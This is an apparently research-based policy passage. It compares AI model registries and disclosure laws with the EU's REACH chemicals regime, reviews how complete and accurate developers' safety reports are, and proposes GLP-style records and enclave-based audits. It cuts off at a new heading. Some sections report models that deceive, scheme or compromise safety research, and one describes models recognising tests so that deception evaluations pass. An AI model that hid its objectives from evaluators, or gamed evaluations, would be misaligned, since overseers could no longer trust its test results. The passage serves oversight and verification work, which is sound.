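Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act does not list separate fields for the model version, the test, the conditions and the score, so a developer could arguably comply by posting its usual paragraphs in a file that a computer can open. That would make the claims easier to collect but no easier to verify. If every summary had those fields, software could flag a score that changed between two filings,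 or a version that no test covered.

California has no register of developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, sets out the duties that took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The required contents, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, match New York's almost item for item, but California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires detail on how the developer "handles" it. New York's wording seems to require developers to describe their actual practice, which an auditor could test more easily than a general approach.

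A developer that has published nothing is harder to notice without a register. California's law covers companies based on how much computing power they used, which outsiders can usually only estimate. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it makes its annual recommendations on the law's definitions. New York's list will solve only part of the problem, because a company missing from it may have broken the law or may be below the threshold.

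### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and biometrics, and for general-purpose models. Only the rules for high-risk systems provide for a detailed public database. Under Articles 49 and 71, a provider must register itself and each high-risk system before putting the system on the market. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. The European Commission runs the database, and anyone can read most of it. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

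As adopted in 2024, Annex VIII of the act requires much more than New York's statement:

- the provider's name and contact details, and the system's trade name
- its intended purpose, with a brief description of the data it uses and how it works
- whether it is on the market, and in which countries
- any certificate from an outside assessor
- the provider's signed declaration that the system meets the law
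- the instructions for use, except for systems in law enforcement, migration and border control

Some of the information that providers file can be tested. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An official can therefore compare the purpose given in the entry with the provider's advertising. The instructions matter more, because Article 13 requires them to state the accuracy the provider found in testing. An entry for a program that screens job applications would include an accuracy figure that someone could try to reproduce. The provider keeps the detailed records behind that figure and must show them to the authorities on request.

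A provider must register a system used in one of these areas even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk, for example because the system only does a narrow preparatory task. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the act, kept it. In the 2024 version of the act, the provider had to name the exemption it relied on and briefly give its grounds.

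Such an entry works much like a waiver under REACH. An authority can disagree with the provider's argument only if it knows the argument exists. If providers did not have to register these systems, the database would be missing the ones that most need review.

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems in these areas, 16 months later than planned. The duty to register presumably starts to matter then too, since it depends on the rules that make a system high-risk. The rules for systems built into products with their own safety laws follow on 2 August 2028.

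The developer's virus claim would not be in this database, because the claim concerns a general-purpose model.

### Documentation for general-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the contents, such as the model's architecture and size, the origin of its training data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. The provider must also document how it tested the model and what it found. It must publish a summary of the training content, but it gives the technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only if the office requests it.

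More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Its documentation must describe its evaluations in detail, with their criteria, metrics and results, as well as any attempts to make the model misbehave. A developer that relied on the 24% score would have to record the score and its method in this documentation, but only the AI Office and national authorities could ask to see it.

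Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Unlike New York's list, it names models, which makes it a better starting point for an audit. But the Commission doesn't have to publish test results alongside the names.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to a REACH filing. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet the act's requirements. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a confidential safety and security document called a model report. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases.

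A model report describes the model and explains why the developer considers its risks acceptable. It also includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The report would give the 24% score and the developer's argument for why a model with that score is safe to release. An official could examine both the capability claim and the safety claim that depends on it. The official could also use the samples to check whether the scorers had marked a few of the answers sensibly, which can't be done from the percentage alone.

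Unlike a REACH dossier, a model report is voluntary. A developer that declines to sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the act. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to the text from Osborne Clarke. A model that a developer uses only in-house may therefore never need a model report, while the three American states require a quarterly summary of the risks from such use.

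### China's filing procedure

Chinese authorities receive evidence before a service opens to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a provider to carry out a security assessment and make a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The provider applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the branch passes the application on to the national body.

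The application includes a safety self-assessment, information on the training data and the rules for labelling it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The results the provider reports include how often the model gave acceptable answers and how often it refused to answer, using sample sizes from a national standard. Officials can repeat such tests because they have the questions and can use the service. A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

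The regulator's published lists give the public the name of the service, the company, the province and the filing number, but not the self-assessment. The standard deals mainly with unlawful and politically sensitive content, biased answers and the rights of others. A provider could pass without testing whether its model helps people grow viruses, so the 24% figure might not appear in the file.

In practice, a public service cannot launch until the regulator accepts what the law calls a filing. This makes the procedure closer to a licence than to registration under REACH, and it puts the regulator in a strong position to ask for more evidence.

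### Two proposals for a model registry

Academics and policy researchers have proposed registries that would list models themselves. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, would require developers to describe the size, training methods, training data and "known capabilities" of each large model. The registration threshold would be near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would file these descriptions confidentially with the government, but would not hand over the model or training data.

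*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-authored, develops the idea in much more detail. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. An entry would cover the developer, the model's size and architecture, the computing power, data and hardware behind it, its functions, its security and how the developer monitors it after release. It would also include the method and results of any evaluations the developer carried out.

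This design would put the 24% score and the test conditions in the register. An auditor could select a model and find its capability claims in the same entry, as ECHA can with a chemical. But the developer would have to report only the tests it had run. McKernon and colleagues want a minimal registry that has no mandatory standards and mostly collects information developers already have. They say REACH requires more extensive safety data than the US Food and Drug Administration's registries, but they do not propose an equivalent of REACH's annexes. The term "known capabilities" in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal has the same problem, since a developer that never tested for help with viruses would have little to report.

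Both groups would reply that a registry can be useful before it holds much evidence. McKernon and colleagues point out that registration often comes first in legal enforcement because it identifies someone the authorities can hold responsible. Hadfield and colleagues argue that governments first need to know who is building the largest models, and can decide on stricter rules later. A small filing also takes developers little effort and reveals few secrets. These are good reasons to start with identities, and they also support New York's disclosure statement, but they don't show that such a register would help anyone verify a safety claim.

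### Comparison with a REACH dossier

The registers in New York and Illinois record who the registrants are, and the evidence is in other documents. This separation is weaker elsewhere. Entries in the EU's high-risk database include instructions with accuracy figures, and the Chinese regulator receives test results in the same application that leads to a public listing. McKernon and colleagues propose putting evaluation results in the register.

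Evidence kept outside the register can be easier to scrutinise, since any researcher can read and criticise a system card on a developer's website, whereas a model report is confidential. A single file also doesn't guarantee quality, as many REACH dossiers fail their checks. The larger problem is that New York's disclosure statement doesn't link a listed company to its current models and the claims it makes about each. If developers had to give every model version an identifier and use it in the register, the transparency report and the test records, an auditor could trace a claim across all three. This would cost very little compared with running the tests.

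The American laws also have no equivalent of REACH's annexes, and refer instead to assessments made under the developer's own framework. A New York official who found no virus test in a transparency report could call it incomplete only if the developer had promised one in its framework. Two developers could therefore comply fully while testing for different things, and their filings would be hard to compare.

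| Regime or proposal | Who files, and about what | What the official list shows | Where the test results are | Who can read the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Each maker or importer, about each substance | Company, substance and much of the dossier | Study summaries in the dossier | ECHA and national authorities; the public for much of it |
| New York | Large developers, about themselves | Developers that have filed | Transparency report and internal-use summary | The public for the report; the state office for the summary |
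| Illinois | Large developers, about themselves | Developers that have filed | Same two documents, with the report's risk summaries machine-readable | The public for the report; state authorities for the summary |
| California | No registration | No list | Same two documents | The public for the report; the Office of Emergency Services for the summary |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers, about each system | Company, system, purpose and usually instructions | Accuracy figures in the instructions; the rest in technical documentation | The public for most instructions; authorities for the rest |
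| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers, about each model | Names of models | Technical documentation and, for signatories of the code, the model report | The AI Office; national authorities can request the documentation |
| China | Providers, about each public service | Service, company, province and filing number | Safety self-assessment | The Cyberspace Administration |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Developers, about each large model | Not specified; filings are confidential | No test results required, only known capabilities | The government |
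| McKernon and colleagues | Developers, about each model or family of models | Limited by confidentiality | The register entry, for any tests the developer ran | The government |

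## How complete and accurate developers' safety reports have been

ECHA publishes the results of its compliance checks, but no regulator appears to have released comparable figures for AI filings. Evidence on the quality of developers' reports comes from academics, nonprofits and, in one case, a competitor. Most of them scored reports on whether they included certain information, and few could test whether that information was true.

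### What developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each defining what a company must disclose to satisfy it. Some companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on six others. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, including Meta (down 29 points) and OpenAI (down 14), so new entrants such as xAI cannot explain the whole fall. The researchers also rewrote many indicators, which may explain some of it.

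Many indicators concern matters such as training data and energy use, so an average of 41 doesn't mean that 59% of safety information was missing. Wan and colleagues found that companies reported a wide range of evaluations but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that saw the answers in training will score too high. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this hurts the developer by making the model look riskier than it is.

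The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more directly with risk. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators. The grades also reflect matters such as military contracts and policy positions, so they don't measure the quality of reports. The grading sheets are more useful here because they list the risks for which each company reported testing its flagship model.

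| Risk | Companies that reported tests | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai (gave a score, but not as a risk assessment), Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |
| Automating AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |
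| Deception or scheming | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |
| Manipulating people | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |

None of the nine developers reported a new human uplift trial for its flagship model. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that tests whether people do a dangerous task better with a model's help. Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version of its model, and an outside laboratory had run one that included an older Gemini model.

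Makers of image and video generators disclose less. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documentation of 14 widely used generators for tests related to child safety. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. According to the paper, a company may have safeguards that it has not documented.

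A report can also mention a test but omit details needed to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most tests against a rubric, and all three authors then settled disagreements. The companies could object before the results became final.

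Not every criterion applies to every test, so the totals differ. The o3 report met 11 of 20 criteria at least partly for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. For seven criteria, no report earned even partial credit. For example, none gave a sample question, fully described how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

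Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so a wider sample would probably have scored lower. But the companies wrote the reports before the standard existed, and McCaslin had helped write it. Some later reports meet more of its criteria. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives the number of questions and the experts' results for several biological tests.

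In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) asked on a much larger scale whether anyone could rerun a published test. Their software collected 101,955 results on 5,816 models and looked for a few basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 180 pairs of model and test that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings on average and developers gave 0.0%. The software draws on leaderboards and shared databases, so it may have missed settings that developers gave elsewhere, such as in a system card.

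### Whether the numbers are true

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Comparing a developer's figure with someone else's is a partial check, but it is seldom possible. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. They identified 181 sets of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%). The organisations may have used different settings, and some variation is due to chance, so these differences don't show that anyone reported a false number.

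Developers also copy one another's figures. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Developers retested the rival models under the same conditions for only eight of the reports, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. A copied score may be accurate and still mislead if the rival model was tested under harder conditions.

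In some cases outsiders have supported the developer's account. OpenAI wrote that its internal tests found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, meaning somewhat more prone to act against its developers' intentions, but found no evidence of severe problems. Apollo Research, an independent lab that tests models for deception, found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models. OpenAI had volunteered an unflattering result, and Apollo's findings were consistent with OpenAI's overall assessment. However, Apollo tested a pre-release version, and its finding was only relative to other models.

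Anthropic has also published bad news about its own products. Its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes a finding by the UK government's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers criticise the emphasis, not the accuracy of the figures. They say Anthropic reported this and other setbacks quietly under a reassuring headline, and they found a similar pattern in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5.

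Simula also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals did about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although the company had stopped sharing some details. But the reviewers did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on in-house tools, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't get.

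### Choosing which score to publish

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which accurate scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

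Luck alone can then raise the published score. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the true level. That score is recorded accurately, but it is inadequate evidence of how good the model is. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that the site showed Cohere's model to voters too rarely. They disclosed this, and also tested private versions of their own to measure the advantage of testing several.

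A developer making a safety claim would gain by publishing its lowest score instead of its highest. If it tested how much 27 versions of a model help with growing viruses and reported only the weakest result, luck would make the model look safer. Singh and colleagues didn't study safety tests, so how often developers do this is unknown. Besides the reported score, an auditor would need to know how many versions the developer tested and how many times.

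Developers also choose which tests to report. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed model releases by six companies in the year to October 2026 and found 39 with public coding scores, drawn from 26 benchmarks. This wide choice lets developers pick tests that flatter their models, but there are also good reasons to drop a test. Anthropic noted in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the leading models now solve nearly all hacking exercises of one standard type, which makes those exercises less useful for measuring progress.

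### Accurate numbers that do not support the conclusion

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1, using a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's result therefore understated o3's improvement and the increase in risk that came with it, possibly because the format was too easy to reveal the difference. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

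Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took the harder version of the virology test. Still, readers of Google's report could see that the model had improved but couldn't tell that it already scored about as well as specialists.

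*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers of open-weight models often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without saying how they tested it or when its safeguards fail. Such a warning is almost certainly true, but it is too vague for an auditor to check.

Even a well-documented test may be inadequate for some claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has a capability but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. Suppose 99% of harmless models pass a deception test, and 90% of deceptive models also pass because they recognise the test. An official who gave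 a model a 10% chance of being deceptive before the test should still give it a chance of about 9% after it passes.

The same test would be much stronger evidence if deceptive models were worse at hiding their deception, so the argument depends on how well these models can recognise tests. Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, citing research in which simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors usually lack.

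### Developers' own promises

California's law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so their reports are also evidence of whether they did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) offers the state guidance on implementing the law, but most public evidence on compliance in its first year comes from individual disputes.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

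Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's side. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test whether the model could work independently for long periods. Critics could raise the issue partly because OpenAI had disclosed so much, but no independent body could settle it before the release.

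Gallagher also describes a case that resembles read-across under REACH. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and its score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then that Google had run additional ones and that these confirmed the update was safe. But such a large jump was a good reason to doubt that the old results still applied.

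xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

Gallagher picked these cases because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often developers break their promises. Developers can also avoid breaking promises by making weaker ones. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, and Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic could follow the legal framework and report on it accurately even if it had committed to little. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends letting developers decide what their frameworks contain, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the right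 standards.

### Reading one risk claim

Anthropic claims in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the model "does not cross the Automated R&D capability threshold". Under the company's framework, a model crosses this threshold if it can greatly accelerate AI research. The claim matters because such a model could make AI improve faster than people can test it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the card, Anthropic bases the claim partly on how fast its models are improving, which it tracks with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. If AI were doing much of the research, the models should improve faster, but Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of the pace. It also says that Opus 4.7 does not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Its responsible scaling officer,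 who oversees the framework, reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing how they worked.

The card is fairly complete on this point. It gives the claim and the reasons for it, and reports staff surveys and tests on research tasks, such as training a language model. It even states that Anthropic did not use the task results to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Checking the report's accuracy is harder. To recalculate the pace of progress, an outsider would need the score of every model in the calculation, including any that Anthropic hadn't released. Readers also can't question the employees who spoke to the officer or see how each person answered the surveys.

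Another weakness of the evidence on pace is that progress up to the release of Opus 4.7 reflects research done with earlier models. If Opus 4.7 sped up that research, the effect would show mainly in later models. The claim therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the officer, who works for the company that wants to sell the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

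The claim has some support, because Anthropic had already surveyed staff about how much a more capable model, Mythos Preview, helped them. If Mythos Preview could not replace Anthropic's researchers, Opus 4.7 probably couldn't either. An official could reasonably find the claim plausible from the card, but would need the survey responses and staff interviews to judge whether it was well founded.

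## Tracing a reported result back to its records

An official who doubts a number in a safety report can ask for the records behind it and check whether they lead to the same number. This usually takes much less work than repeating the test. American regulators learned the value of such checks from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private company in Illinois that once ran more than a third of the country's toxicology tests.

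### Industrial Bio-Test

Chemical and drug companies paid IBT to test their products on animals and sent its reports to regulators as evidence of safety. In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looked at IBT's study of the painkiller naproxen and thought it unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and examined the raw data. An abbreviation he didn't know appeared repeatedly in the notes. It meant that an animal's body had decomposed too badly to examine.

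Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that staff had not weighed the animals at some intervals and that a manager had made up numbers to fill the gaps. Prosecutors said that IBT's report on an antibacterial agent used in soap left out many of the animal deaths. *Non-clinical studies in the process of new drug development* lists faults that inspectors found at other laboratories in the 1970s, such as blood results taken from a different study and raw data altered to fit the final report. A regulator who read only the reports could not have noticed these faults.

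The FDA audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618 (71%) because the data did not match how IBT had run the studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged that it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data (EPA 1983), and many of them then needed lengthy retesting. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reports 801 invalid tests on 140 chemicals.

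These totals don't show how many studies IBT fabricated because, according to its account of the review, EPA also treated a study as invalid if the company relying on it chose not to audit it. For the rest, reviewers first checked whether the raw data supported the final report and, if so, whether the study met the agency's guidelines.

Gross saw that something was badly wrong at IBT after two visits to the laboratory. In October 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government. The trial lasted six months and produced more than 17,000 pages of transcript, according to Judge Cudahy's opinion for the appeals court.

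### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA proposed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1976, and they took effect in June 1979, according to *35 Years of GLP in Germany*. EPA issued its own GLP rules in 1983. Its current rules for pesticide studies are in *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), available in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

Before a study starts, its director signs and dates a written protocol that sets out the purpose, the methods and the proposed statistical analysis. Staff can change the protocol later, but they must record each change and the reason for it.

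The laboratory keeps all the raw data, which are the original records needed to reconstruct the study and evaluate the report. Staff date and sign their entries, and a correction must not obscure the original entry. For a study that supports a product's approval, the laboratory keeps the records for at least five years after the company submits the results, and for as long as the company holds the permit.

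It must also keep letters about how to interpret the data. Documents from later lawsuits show why these letters are useful. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft that described one of its chemicals as slightly likely to cause tumours. After Monsanto objected, IBT changed the text to say the chemical did not appear to cause cancer.

A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and checks that the final report matches the raw data. It also keeps a schedule of all the laboratory's studies, sorted by substance, which makes it harder to hide a study with an unwelcome result.

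Government inspectors can visit the laboratory and copy its records. If the laboratory refuses, EPA will not accept its data in support of a product. The company must still submit any results the law requires, so it cannot hide bad results by refusing an inspection. Inspectors normally don't see the quality unit's own notes on problems, presumably so that the unit can write frankly. EPA Journal's *Regulating Pesticides* (1984) describes a "vigorous laboratory audit program" that EPA set up to enforce the rules.

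Nobody knows how common fraud was before these rules, so it is hard to say how much they prevented. The authorities audited IBT because they already suspected it, so its failure rate is weak evidence about other laboratories. But the rules make fabrication harder. Someone who invents a set of body weights must also forge dated and signed entries, and get them past colleagues whose job is to compare them with the report.

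### The same records for an AI evaluation

In the earlier example, a developer reports that its model answered 24% of 150 virology questions correctly, or 36. To make this figure traceable, the developer would send the registry a short plan before running the test. GLP lets a laboratory keep its own protocol, but an AI developer can repeat a test in hours and write a new plan to suit the result, so the registry should hold a dated copy.

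In the plan, the developer can give a hash of each file instead of revealing the questions or the model. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly create a different file that matches it. An auditor who later receives the questions can therefore confirm from the hash that they are the ones the developer committed to.

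Each record would expose a different false statement:

| Record | False statement it would expose |
|---|---|
| Plan lodged before the run | "We chose this measure in advance", when the developer picked the lowest of several afterwards |
| Hash of the model weights | "The model on sale scored 24%", when an earlier version did |
| Hash of the test set | "We used the standard 150 questions", when the developer had replaced some with harder ones |
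| Hash of the prompts and settings | "We tried to get the model's best answers", when the settings cut it off after a few words |
| Full log of questions, answers and marks | "It got 36 right", when it got 62 right, or when software crashes counted as wrong answers |
| Version of the grader, the program or person that marks the answers | "We marked it like last year's model", when the new grader was stricter |
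| List of all runs, including discarded ones | "We ran the test once", when the developer ran it five times and reported the lowest score |

An auditor would first compare the hash in the log with the hash of the model that customers use. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the hash should also cover its standing instructions, filters and tools, since these affect the answers. The auditor would then count the marks and re-mark a sample of the stored answers, which doesn't require running the model. The EU code's minimum of five samples per evaluation is too few to recount a score.

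The list of runs is the hardest record to verify, because a hash can prove that a file has not changed but cannot prove that no other file existed. GLP exempts exploratory studies, and developers would reasonably want the same exemption for the many quick tests they run during training. But it would be easier to abuse in AI, because a developer who wanted a better result could rerun 150 questions the same afternoon, while a laboratory would need another two years to repeat a two-year feeding study. A registry could exempt early versions of a model and require the developer to list every run of a reported test on versions close to release. Auditors could then compare the list with the usage records of the developer's computers.

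### Enclaves

A developer could also forge the log before hashing it, much as IBT staff invented body weights. A language model can quickly write thousands of plausible wrong answers, and the hash would match the forged log. An inspector might catch the forgery by interviewing staff or checking the usage records, but special hardware offers a more direct safeguard.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's operator cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. Through this process, called remote attestation, someone elsewhere can check the signature to learn which program is running.

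Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design an audit for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts and proves which software it is running.
3. The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
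4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, program and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

Customers who use the model in another enclave can later check that it is the one the auditor tested.

The signed statement proves that a specific program produced the score from a specific model and set of questions, so a forged log or a swapped model would fail the check. It cannot show that the questions were good or that the developer had not trained the model on them. In this design the auditor supplies the questions, so the audit is partly a new test. A developer could use the same method to produce signed records of its own evaluations, but it could still try them outside the enclave first and record only the run it liked.

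The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran it in Amazon enclaves that had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and had to compress it to fit. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary processor cores. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

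Newer measurements suggest that the overhead could be much lower, although they cover ordinary model use rather than a complete audit. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a protected GPU handled 11.5–20.2% less work than an unprotected one, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for the attestation itself.

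The largest models need many GPUs working together, but the protected GPUs available to Schnabl and colleagues did not support this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. These systems remove one obstacle to auditing a frontier model in an enclave, but a full audit at that scale would still go well beyond the 8-billion-parameter prototype.

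A compressed model may also perform differently from the full one. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full model on a GPU scored 58.9%, although their settings also differed. The design includes a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two perform alike. Relying on an audit of the compressed model to judge the full one would therefore be a form of read-across, and the audit would understate the full model's danger if compression weakened knowledge of virology.

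The auditor must also trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the strength of an attestation depends partly on trust in the chip maker's systems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that chip makers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks for speed. That may suit a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it mostly trusts. In an audit, however, the developer may own the computers and have a reason to tamper with them, so it would be safer to run the test in a data centre that the developer does not control. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on different makers' hardware, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model.

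### Zero-knowledge proofs

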